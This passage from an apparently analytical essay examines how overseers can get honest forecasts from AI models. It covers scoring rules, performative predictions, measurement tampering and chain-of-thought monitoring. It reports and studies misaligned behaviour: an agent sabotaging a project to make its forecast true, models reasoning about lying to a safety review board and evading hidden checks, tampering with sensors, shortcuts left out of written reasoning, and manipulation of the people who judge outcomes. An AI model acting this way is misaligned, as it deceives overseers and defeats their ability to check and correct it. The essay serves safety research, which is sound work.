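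This fixes the incentive without any random choice, but the overseers learn less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best, how much value to expect from it, and evidence that the decision doesn't affect. Any reward for predicting further details would give the model an incentive to recommend an action whose details are easy to predict. Suppose the best plan for a bridge has ten equally likely results, while a bad plan has one certain result. A model rewarded for predicting the exact result would recommend the bad plan. So overseers might learn a plan's expected value, but the model would have no strict incentive to honestly report the chance that the bridge collapses.

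Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem. If overseers know that any two actions differ in expected value by some minimum amount, they can add a bonus for accurate forecasts that is too small to make a worse action attractive. The model then has a reason to describe the chosen action's results fully. But as long as overseers always take the action that looks best, no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about the actions they reject.

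Shares also require overseers to measure how well the project went. Hudson objects that people struggle to specify everything they value, and that the outcome might change their values or their ability to report them honestly. In the SmartVault, a model whose shares are worth more if the camera shows a diamond would have an incentive to recommend a plan that fakes the footage. The section "Tampered records and changed observers" covers this danger.

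### Facts beyond any experiment

Not every unobserved fact concerns a rejected option. Some concern what really happened, in places or ways that no observer can reach.

Experiences are one example. A patient may receive one drug that paralyses the muscles and another that prevents new memories. If the anaesthetic fails, the patient could be in pain throughout an operation without showing it at the time or reporting it afterwards. Doctors can monitor brain activity, but they learned what the readings mean from people who could say how they felt.

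A fact can also be impossible to observe because its traces are gone. Many servers overwrite their activity logs after a few weeks. If an intruder read a file without changing it and nobody kept a copy of the logs, there may be no evidence left of the intrusion. Distance can also make a fact impossible to observe. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves a sufficiently remote galaxy today will never reach Earth.

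What people would value after long reflection is harder to classify. People can reflect, but each person does so only once and along one path, and might have reached a different conclusion after hearing the same arguments in a different order. A model's claim about what people would want if they knew more and thought longer is therefore partly counterfactual, because it concerns conditions that people may never be able to create.

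The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of truth seems to rule out permanently hidden facts. In his 1878 essay "How to Make Our Ideas Clear", he held that a true opinion is one that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. By this definition, a claim that no investigation could ever settle is not true.

Peirce saw the obvious objection that the past is full of small facts people have forgotten forever. It is hard to believe that lost ancient books had no particular contents just because nobody can now read them. He replied that the unknown will always vastly exceed the known, but that nobody is entitled to assume that any particular meaningful question would remain unanswered if people investigated it far enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier, hardly anyone would have expected to learn what distant stars are made of, and asked how anyone could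 know what science would find after ten thousand years, or a billion.

Peirce's reply is a fair warning against declaring a fact unknowable too soon, and Neptune's discovery supports it. But it doesn't help overseers, because it concerns what people *would* find if they investigated for long enough, and overseers have to rely on what they do find before a decision. It also doesn't explain how investigators could recover a book after every trace of it had gone. They might keep improving their instruments forever and still have nothing to examine.

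In the 1878 essay, Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anyone presses on it. He thought that calling it hard or soft made no factual difference, since nothing ever tested it. In 1905 he took this back and insisted that the diamond really was hard, because it *would have* resisted pressure. The later view is much more plausible, and it means that a counterfactual claim can be true even if nobody ever tests it.

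### Whether a fact without visible effects can matter

The optimist also answers that overseers want to prevent harm, and harm is an effect. On this view, a fact that never has an observable effect can't hurt anyone, so it isn't relevant to safety and the hopeful argument doesn't need to cover it.

Many facts that are never observed don't matter, such as how many leaves were on a certain tree in 1850. But a fact can affect the world without affecting what overseers see, so going unobserved doesn't make it unimportant.

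Suppose a model always reports a survival probability of 0 for treatment A and 0.1 for treatment B. The overseers use B every time, and 90 of every 100 patients die. They would see the same thing whether A was useless or would have saved half of the patients. In the second case, the model's false report leads to about 40 avoidable deaths per 100 patients, but the overseers can't tell from the deaths they see that any were avoidable. They could find out by trying A on some patients, and in medicine they should. They can't do that when the model has described A as a threat to the whole country.

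The paralysed patient poses a different problem because the unobserved fact is itself the harm. An optimist could save the claim by defining safety as the absence of visible damage, but that definition would exclude a harm that most people want a safe operation to prevent.

Safety also depends on risks that never turn into harm. A nuclear reactor may run for forty years with an emergency cooling system that would have failed if anyone had needed it. Even if nobody is hurt, the operators have exposed a region to a danger they would have refused to accept. They need to know about the defect before they run the reactor for another forty years, but they can't learn about it from forty years without an emergency. Engineers can test a cooling system by shutting the reactor down, simulating the emergency and watching the pumps. To find out whether a model would betray them, overseers need a test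 that the model can't tell from a real opportunity, and that is safe to run even if the model would betray them.

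## Predictions a model can make come true

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome, but overseers want a model's knowledge so that they can act on it, and their actions can change the outcome.

A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is a *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something, as when a person apologises by saying "I apologise". In one of the paper's examples, a navigation app names the fastest way home from a concert, and the drivers who follow it jam the road. In another, a bank's model gives a customer a high risk of default, the bank charges more interest, and the customer becomes more likely to default. The paper also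 describes American school districts that predict which pupils won't graduate so that they can help them, and hope to prove the predictions wrong. Scoring the districts' model on outcomes would count its prediction as an error whenever the help worked.

A forecast that affects its own outcome is accurate only if it is still right after people have reacted to it. If p is the forecast probability and f(p) is the real probability once the forecast is out, a *fixed point* is a forecast for which f(p) = p. If f(p) changes without sudden jumps as p changes, there is at least one fixed point. If f(p) also always changes by less than p does, there is exactly one.

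If a small change in a forecast can cause a large change in the outcome, there may be no accurate forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government introduces social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast of 80% then leads to no outbreak and a forecast of 30% makes one certain, so both are wrong, as any other forecast would be.

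### The bank run

Having several fixed points causes a different problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the real chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

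The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The newspaper could print any of the three and be right. The function comes from Oesterheld and colleagues. The losses below are a separate calculation that applies the Brier rule to it.

| Forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.240 |
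| 0.9 | 90% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasting that a run is certain has the lowest loss, although it is slightly inaccurate and very probably ruins the bank. Even among accurate forecasts, the rule gives 0.1 and 0.9 the same loss, but the bank probably survives after a forecast of 0.1 and probably fails after a forecast of 0.9.

The formula for the expected Brier loss explains this. With the new notation, it becomes

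f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

In ordinary forecasting, the forecast affects only the second term, the penalty for inaccuracy. Here it also affects the first, the real uncertainty about the event. An honest forecast of 0.1 has an uncertainty term of 0.09 and no penalty for inaccuracy. For a forecast of 1, the uncertainty term is about 0.051 and the penalty is only 0.003. The forecaster loses a little accuracy but makes the event more predictable, so the sum of the two terms is lower. A model that makes false forecasts about rejected actions gains in the same way, but in the bank example nobody has to reject an action, and the newspaper can score every forecast it prints.

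The example is artificial. With somewhat different numbers, forecasting no run would give the lowest loss, and the score would help the bank. The Brier rule favours whichever outcome the forecast can make most certain, and it's a matter of luck whether people want that outcome.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no scoring rule can solve the problem in general. A rule is *strictly* proper if, in ordinary forecasting, the honest report is the only one with the best expected score. For every strictly proper rule, they prove that there are worlds with exactly one accurate forecast in which some inaccurate forecast scores better. Such worlds aren't rare. If f is chosen at random in a suitably smooth way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

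The error does have a limit, which depends on how much influence the forecast has. Let L be the most that the real probability can move for each unit of change in the forecast. For the Brier rule and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|.

If each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the real chance by 0.3 points, and only a forecast of 70% would be accurate, the model minimizes its expected loss by forecasting 85%. Its expected loss is then about 0.201, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast of 70%. Forecasting 85% makes the real chance 74.5%, so the error is 10.5 percentage points, the most the limit allows. If the forecast had a tenth of that influence, the error could be at most 1.5 points, so overseers can mostly ignore the problem when few people react to a forecast.

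For yes-or-no events, overseers can make the error as small as they like with a specially designed scoring rule, provided that they know a limit on the forecast's influence. However, the stakes under such a rule are extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues' version makes accuracy near a probability of 2/3 exponentially more important than accuracy near 1/2, and they prove that any rule with the same guarantee has similarly uneven stakes. A person paid by such a rule might earn millions for a good forecast in one range and a few cents in another, and a model trained on it might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. If there are several fixed points, the rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain size.

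To see how large the errors are, the researchers simulated random worlds with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast in each. In the 948 simulations that finished, the straight-line distance between the forecast's five probabilities and the real ones averaged 0.10, and the distance between the forecast and the fixed point averaged 0.15. In a quarter of the worlds, the forecast was within about 0.04 of the real probabilities. The forecast's influence on the outcome was random and often strong in these worlds, so the results show that large errors are possible but are weak evidence of how often real forecasts would be this far off.

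These results all concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when it picks the best-scoring forecast. Training doesn't have to produce such a forecaster. Developers could instead publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, train the model towards that frequency as though the forecast hadn't affected it, and repeat the process with the new forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind, including repeated gradient descent, lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Prediction markets also end up close to fixed points if each trader has only a small share of the market.

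In the bank example, this kind of retraining removes the incentive to cause a run, but the bank's fate then depends on where the forecasts happen to start. If the first forecast is 0.55, the real chance is slightly lower, and the forecasts drift down to 0.1. A first forecast of 0.65 is slightly below the real chance, so the forecasts drift up to 0.9. Both series end in an accurate forecast, so overseers who checked only for accuracy would be equally satisfied with either.

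### Accident, selection and action

A forecast may influence events even though nothing aimed for that result. A model may choose the forecast with the best expected score, taking into account how each possible forecast would influence events. Or an agent may make a forecast and then act to make it come true. These three cases call for different evidence and different remedies.

A model can accidentally influence the outcome it predicts just because people react to the prediction, and the navigation app and the bank show how easily this happens. There are fewer measurements of this effect than examples of it. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, knew of no dataset designed to study how predictions change the outcomes they predict.

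Research on the second possibility goes back to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), in which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike asked when a learning system will change its own data to make its task easier. In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step, so a learner can improve its later score by making a worse prediction now.

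The learners almost never used the trick when trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a learner to reduce the error it has just made. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned the trick, although the measure of success was still prediction error. Gradient descent alone had not trained the learners to use the trick, because it never connected a prediction with its later benefits. Population-based training copied learners that had done well for any reason, including by making their own world easier to predict.

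A simulated news recommender behaved similarly. With population-based training, it predicted users' clicks more accurately, but it changed their interests more and drove some types of user away faster. Only learners with an accuracy above 60% caused more change than the ordinary ones. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

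These learners were tiny and very different from today's language models, but overseers who follow the hopeful argument would select in much the same way if they deployed several versions of a model, waited for the outcomes, and kept the version with the best record. A version whose forecasts made events more predictable would have an advantage, even if its training had never rewarded it for influencing events.

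Hudson lists selection as one of four ways a model could come to choose forecasts by expected score. The model might also search through possible forecasts, because developers built it to or because it learned to. Developers might also create powerful models by some method other than gradient updates. The fourth way starts with training on past events, which makes it the most awkward for the forecasting experiments described earlier. On past events, a model that reports its real probability gives the same answers as one that picks the forecast with the best expected score. Their answers differ only after deployment, when the model knows that people will react to its forecasts.

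Overseers therefore can't use the forecasting experiments to determine which kind of model they have. Even FutureWorld, which used future events, used ones that its small models had no realistic way to influence. The clearest demonstrations of forecasters exploiting their influence are still simulations like those of Krueger and colleagues, and there is too little evidence about current language models to estimate how likely they are to do it.

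People sometimes deliberately make predictions come true. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by listing the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. He knew that people had bet on which words would come up during the call. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that they had bet $84,000 through the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Tangermann, in the magazine *Futurism*, quotes Armstrong's explanation on the call, "I was a little distracted because I was tracking the prediction market". Roberts (2025) reported in *Fortune* that some commentators worried about the ethics and others just found it funny.

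Nothing in these accounts suggests that Armstrong bet on the result. But a trader with the same power could have bet on all five words, said them, and ended up with a perfect forecasting record. Someone who saw only the settled bets couldn't tell that trader from one with real insight into how executives talk.

An AI agent with access to tools could be in the same position. If overseers ask it whether a project will fail, it can forecast failure with certainty and then sabotage the project, earning a Brier loss of zero. Failure is usually easier to guarantee than success, so the incentive favors sabotage. The 2026 incidents at Anthropic happened during hacking tests, so they don't show that a model would cause harm to improve its forecasting score.

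### Asking about each response

If a forecast's accuracy depends on how people react to it, overseers can ask for a separate forecast for each possible reaction. In the Covid example, the two conditional forecasts are a large outbreak without social distancing and none with it. Both stay true whatever the government does after reading them, whereas no single probability of an outbreak is right.

A conditional forecast predicts the outcome for a given response. Boeken and colleagues prove when overseers who know only which things can affect which others can be sure that a correct one exists. They can be sure exactly when the forecast is linked to the outcome only through the response they asked about. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they predict temperatures for several levels of future pollution.

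This condition is hard to meet. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a bank could predict default risk separately for each interest rate, which would account for the effect of charging more. But customers may also change their payment patterns to get a better prediction, and the forecast would still influence them in that way. In the bank-run example, the reaction and the event are almost the same thing, so the forecast "there will be a run if most depositors rush to withdraw" is correct but useless. A forecast of what happens if the government guarantees deposits is more informative, but depositors will read that forecast too and may react to it.

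Even when a correct forecast exists, the model may have no reason to report it. People sometimes respond to accurate forecasts by choosing an option whose results are hard to predict. A model can then improve its score by misleading them about every option, including the one they take. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail for this reason even when conditioning has removed all other influence.

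One of their repairs is to stop charging the model for uncertainty. Suppose overseers have n cases with the same forecast p and the same response, and the event happens in a share r of them. Instead of averaging the Brier losses, they charge the model

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The first part is the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, and the second corrects for the gap that chance alone would produce in a sample of that size. On average, the result equals the squared difference between the forecast and the real probability, so a model gains nothing by making the world more predictable.

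Under this rule, all three fixed points in the bank example have an expected loss of 0, and a forecast of a certain run has an expected loss of about 0.003. The rule removes the incentive to forecast certain disaster, but it gives the model no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. It also needs at least two cases, so a lender with thousands of similar loans could use it, but overseers deciding whether to hand over a power grid could not, because they have only one case.

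### Making forecasters compete

To keep models from lying about rejected actions, Hudson asks two or more of them for conditional forecasts and scores each one against the others. A model's score is its accuracy on the chosen action minus the average accuracy of the other models. If the chosen action is easy to predict, every model's accuracy rises equally and the increase cancels out.

In the earlier example, action A succeeds half the time and action B succeeds 10% of the time. A single model gained by forecasting a 0% chance of success for A, so that the overseers chose B. Now suppose two models make forecasts and the overseers believe the higher forecast for each action.

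| Forecasts for A | Action taken | First model's expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both forecast 0.5 | A | 0 |
| First forecasts 0, second forecasts 0.5 | A | −0.25 |
| Both forecast 0 | B | 0 |
| First forecasts 0.5, second forecasts 0 | A | +0.25 |

A model that lies alone loses, and if both lie, either can gain by telling the truth, so an agreement to lie is unstable. Hudson proves that when overseers choose this way, they take the best action and get honest forecasts about it whenever each model does the best it can against the others. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and models alike, only such zero-sum rules can achieve this. Unlike giving a model shares in a project, this method doesn't require overseers to specify in the scoring rule how much they value each outcome.

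The models still have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. Overseers can strengthen it by sometimes choosing actions at random. Unlike earlier methods, competition requires them to randomise only among actions they would be willing to take at random if they knew the truth, so they never have to give a catastrophic action any chance of being chosen.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, models became better at predicting the outcome of whichever action the user took but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. The benefit to the user stopped growing early, while with competition both accuracy and benefit kept rising. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model also removed manipulation that the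 model had already learned, and did so faster than training the model in a world where manipulation gave it no advantage.

The proof assumes that every model knows the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments relaxed this assumption a little, but two models with the same blind spot would make the same mistake, and neither would lose points for it. The proof also assumes that the models care only about their scores. If both wanted the overseers to choose B for some other reason, they could agree to lie about A, and each would still score 0, the same as if both had been honest.

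Competition also depends on the forecasts being conditional. Suppose two models give unconditional forecasts of the bank run, and depositors believe the higher one. If one model forecasts 0.1 and the other forecasts 1, the real chance of a run is 94.6%. The model that forecasts 1 has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with about 0.77 for the other, so causing the run now also wins the contest. For the same reason, overseers have to describe actions in detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch. If the model forecasts that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant, they may order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true.

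### Training on a fixed dataset

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to prevent the incentive by never letting the consequences of a model's forecasts affect its training. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its target is the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from that data and some starting assumptions. Developers must not reward it for what happens after deployment or choose between versions by comparing their later track records. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" because training gives it no stake in what its predictions cause.

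The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts by treating the publication of a forecast as an event like any other. In the bank example, it would estimate the actual chance of a run for each number the newspaper might print. Separate code, which people can inspect, would then find the numbers that would be accurate if printed and choose among them by a stated rule, such as preferring the fewest bank failures. If no number would be accurate, the code would look for one that is nearly accurate.

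This division of labour is attractive because the choice between a 10% and a 90% chance of a run no longer depends on a scoring rule or a lucky starting point. But someone has to write the rule for making that choice, which becomes harder when the options differ in ways people don't know how to evaluate.

Hudson's worry about training on past events also applies, because a fixed dataset doesn't reward influence but may not rule out a model that has learned to pick whichever forecast would score best. Bengio and colleagues respond by bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. That chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that the share is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and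 that no training signal would lead to the dangerous predictors. The bound is only as strong as those arguments, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or gaps in the data that would mislead even an ideal reasoner. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The design also conflicts with the hopeful argument, because it forbids the feedback that overseers use when they wait for outcomes and train on them. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to train a new predictor on a larger dataset that includes later observations, which keeps much of the benefit of hindsight. But the previous predictor's forecasts will have caused some of those observations, so a series of such predictors might drift towards one fixed point or another, much like the retrained model in the bank example.

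### Testing for influence

Overseers can sometimes measure whether forecasts affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl assign forecasts at random, as a medical trial assigns treatments, and test whether the outcomes differ. Comparing the cases in which a model predicted an event with those in which it didn't isn't enough, because any good model gives different forecasts to cases that already differ.

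If the event happens with probability a after one forecast and b after the other, they estimate that each group needs about

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Chance of the event after each forecast | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 48 |
| 45% and 55% | 192 |
| 49% and 51% | about 4,800 |
| 1% and 2% | about 1,100 |

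These numbers are somewhat low. With N cases, the expected result only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried their method on records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They detected an effect of position in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was negligible in size, and the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. Because an item's position isn't really a forecast, this mainly shows that the test can work on real data.

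The method suits decisions that people make often and where mistakes do little harm. It doesn't yet handle outcomes that arrive late, and it can miss an effect that raises the chance of an event in some cases and lowers it in others. Random forecasts are also mostly false, so a newspaper couldn't responsibly print random warnings about banks to see what depositors do. Even if a test finds that a forecast influences the outcome, overseers still don't know whether the model was exploiting that influence.

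### Forecasts that nobody reads

The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a simpler remedy in their 2017 paper *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Overseers hide a random selection of the model's forecasts from everyone until the outcomes are known, and score the model only on those. A hidden forecast can't change anyone's behaviour, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. Because the model has no information about which forecasts will stay hidden, it scores best by always reporting the probability that the event would have if nobody read the forecast.

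A model can be trained to forecast what would happen if its forecast were not published, which is a different question from the one overseers usually ask. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing. The model forecasts 30%, but if the newspaper prints that, the real chance falls to 24.6%. The forecast is honest, but it doesn't give the chance of a run once people have read it. For a warning, this may be just what overseers want, since they need to know what will happen if they do nothing.

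Overseers also have to leave some forecasts hidden, and if the model foresees a disaster in one of those cases, nobody will learn of the warning in time to act on it. Overseers can make hidden cases rare, but then they get less feedback, and they may get very little when events take years to settle. They could hide forecasts only when the stakes are low, but the model might notice the difference and treat high-stakes questions as ones that never affect its score.

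An agent that can act can make an unread forecast come true as easily as a published one, so hiding forecasts doesn't prevent this. Competition might make the problem worse, because an agent that forecasts something its rivals consider unlikely, and then causes it, beats them by a wide margin. Overseers can have one model make forecasts without access to tools and another carry out the work. The forecaster then can't sabotage the project to improve its score, but it may not know what the acting model will do, which is often what overseers most need to know.

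## Tampered records and changed observers

An agent that can act can make its prediction come true, or it can get people to record that it came true when it didn't, which may be easier.

Suppose a model knows that a thief will replace the diamond in the SmartVault with a good fake, and that the inspectors won't notice. Overseers ask the model how likely the diamond is to be there next week, and they score its answer against the inspectors' record. The inspectors will record that the diamond is there, so an answer of 5% gets a Brier loss of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1, while an answer of 100% gets a loss of 0. In this case, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for matching the inspectors' mistaken record instead of reporting what it knows.

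*Measurement tampering* means making sensors or records show a good outcome that hasn't happened. Overseers with accurate records can still misjudge an outcome if events have changed what they approve of.

### Ways to look safe

Christiano and colleagues list ways people could look safe on camera without being safe. The left column below is their list, and the other two add illustrations.

| What is wrong | A check that could expose it | What could defeat the check |
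|---|---|---|
| The stored footage never came from the camera | Compare it with a copy kept inside the camera | Someone alters both copies |
| The camera's light detectors fail | Install a second camera | The same fault or attack hits both |
| The camera points at a moving picture of people | Send a visitor | Someone stops the visitor and writes the report |
| The people are lifelike machines | Examine them medically | Someone forges the results |
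| The people are actors trained to look happy | Talk to them in private | The actors expect the conversation |
| They are the original people, but tiny computers control some of their neurons | Scan their brains | The scanner's software hides the computers |

The last row is still science fiction, but the first needs only access to a computer. Sending someone to inspect the vault is the most natural check, but Christiano and colleagues treat that person as one more sensor. They worry most about a case where the SmartVault, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitors and writes their reports for them.

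They also point out that a convincing fake takes work. A screen in front of a camera could show anything, so it shows ordinary life only if someone makes it do so. That is why they want overseers to know how a picture came about. If a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, the usual reason is that nobody touched it. If someone swapped it for a matching one, the footage would look the same but for a different reason. Overseers would only need to learn that the usual explanation is false, not how the swap happened.

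### More sensors and more time

Extra sensors help most when each one has to be fooled separately. If a tampering plan has an even chance of fooling each of ten sensors, independently of the rest, only about one such plan in a thousand fools all ten. But the SmartVault's system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good. If it considers a million tampering plans, about a thousand will pass all ten sensors, and nothing in the search favors an honest plan over these. Real sensors are also rarely independent. For example, an attack on the computer that stores the footage defeats all the cameras at once.

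Waiting has the same strengths and weaknesses, because each later look at the diamond is another measurement. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a record is false. If a false record had a 1% chance of being discovered each day, by some route the model couldn't influence, a year without such a discovery would lower the 10% to about 0.3%. If the model can influence every route, overseers would discover nothing whether or not the record was false, so the chance would still be 10% after a year, or even after fifty.

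Waiting helps only if there is a later check that the model can't interfere with. There are many such checks. For example, overseers can seal a copy of the data before the model starts work, or choose inspection dates at random. But knowing that a check is safe from interference is hard, because it depends on what the model can do, and overseers may not be able to check that.

Some models already reason about later checks. OpenAI has published excerpts of what models wrote in test environments. In one, a model facing an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and catch its workaround for the requirements. In another, a model had to send a second copy of its "private" answers to a safety review board. It inferred that the board couldn't check them and wrote "So we can lie", then worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the two copies.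 In both cases, a check that the model couldn't rule out counted against cheating. The excerpts don't show how common such reasoning is.

### Looking for tampering inside the model

If a model can tamper with every outside check, overseers might look for signs of tampering in its internal calculations instead. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether researchers could find such signs in those calculations.

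The simplest of their four datasets turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. In each program, a vault contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run some commands. Three measurements then record how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest is, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that the other two measurements always look perfect. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements still look perfect. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the measurements look perfect and the diamond is there.

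The researchers trained language models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried to turn them into detectors that could tell real records from fake ones. The detectors could learn from easy examples without tampering. In the harder examples of the diamond dataset, one in five perfect-looking records was fake, and no labels showed the detectors which. The score was the chance that a detector rated a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

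One method used failed tampering attempts to look for successful ones. If two measurements look right and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to tell examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones, then applied it to records in which all three measurements looked right.

| Dataset | What the detector had to find out | Result |
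|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target, or only fool the auditor? | The failed-tampering method did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Did a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits, or did other edits look similar? | The same method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
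| Function correctness | Is a program correct, or does it only pass its tests? | No method did much better than the baselines |

To find the best performance a detector could reach, the researchers trained one on the true answers. It was almost perfect on the stories, so the information was there but hard to extract without those answers. Some detectors trained only on the easy stories did worse than chance on the hard ones, because the pattern they had learned was reversed there.

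These are early results on small models. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples themselves instead of training a model to tamper, and they used GPT-4's opinion as the truth in the stories. Later work has not found a general detector. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used models' internal activity to flag cases substantially different from those seen in training. Their detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better ones.

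The failed-tampering method also depends on the model making attempts that fool only some of the sensors. A model that tampers only when it expects to fool all of them would leave no conflicting measurements to learn from.

### When training changes the record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it as a record of how the models reached the answer. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, describes using one language model to check another model's coding work for cheating. The monitoring model detected far more cheating when it had access to the other model's reasoning than when it had access to only the actions and outputs.

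Training on such a record can make it less informative. Google analysed a small training run to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while shortcut-related features in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

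Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number grew in step with those features.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who relied only on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Google could tell it was growing because it could also examine the solutions.

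The run wasn't part of any production model's training. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The figures aren't evidence that the model set out to deceive anyone. If a model loses points for writing about a shortcut, it can recover them by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training will reinforce either.

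This complicates the hopeful argument, in which overseers train the model on what they observe. Overseers can keep a record informative by reading it and never training on it. Once they train on a record, the model can improve that record directly, so they need to keep other records out of training.

### The paperclip advertisement

Now suppose every record is accurate. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. If overseers ask the real viewer, rather than an actor, whether showing the advertisement was a good idea, the viewer will sincerely say yes.

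Asking the viewer afterwards is a form of hindsight evaluation. Hindsight worked better than foresight in the shopping experiments with simulated outcomes, because the customer who wanted an 8K television still wanted one after the purchase and by then knew whether they had got it. The paperclip enthusiast also knows what happened, but judges it by a new standard. If overseers trained a model on that judgment, they would reward it for showing the advertisement.

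Foresight evaluation would catch this case, because the viewer, if asked today, would say they don't want to spend their life making paperclips. But people also change in ways they are later right to welcome. A student may come to love a subject that would have bored them at sixteen, and if only their sixteen-year-old self could judge, this change would count as damage. Waiting to see whether people approve of a change doesn't show whether it was growth or manipulation, because both can end in sincere approval.

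Even an honest reporter might not mention the advertisement. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that already make sense to people and have clear answers, such as whether the people on camera are alive. An AI system that answers all of these truthfully can still describe an influence as chance when nobody understands it. Their examples of influences that would go unreported include a conversation with a clever manipulator and a virus that slowly changes a person's values with few visible effects at first. They try to guard against such influences by choosing who judges, and don't plan to ask the system about them.

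### Judging from outside the outcome

An AI system that has to please people in the future can earn money and keep options open for them, or it can change them so that they are pleased with less. In a competitive economy, changing them may be much easier. *Decoupled feedback* removes this incentive by having someone judge an outcome they don't live in. For example, if an advertisement could change its viewers, someone who never saw it would judge whether a viewer's life is good. Changing the viewer no longer helps, because the viewer isn't the judge. Foresight evaluation is automatically decoupled, because an action can't influence a judgement that people made before it.

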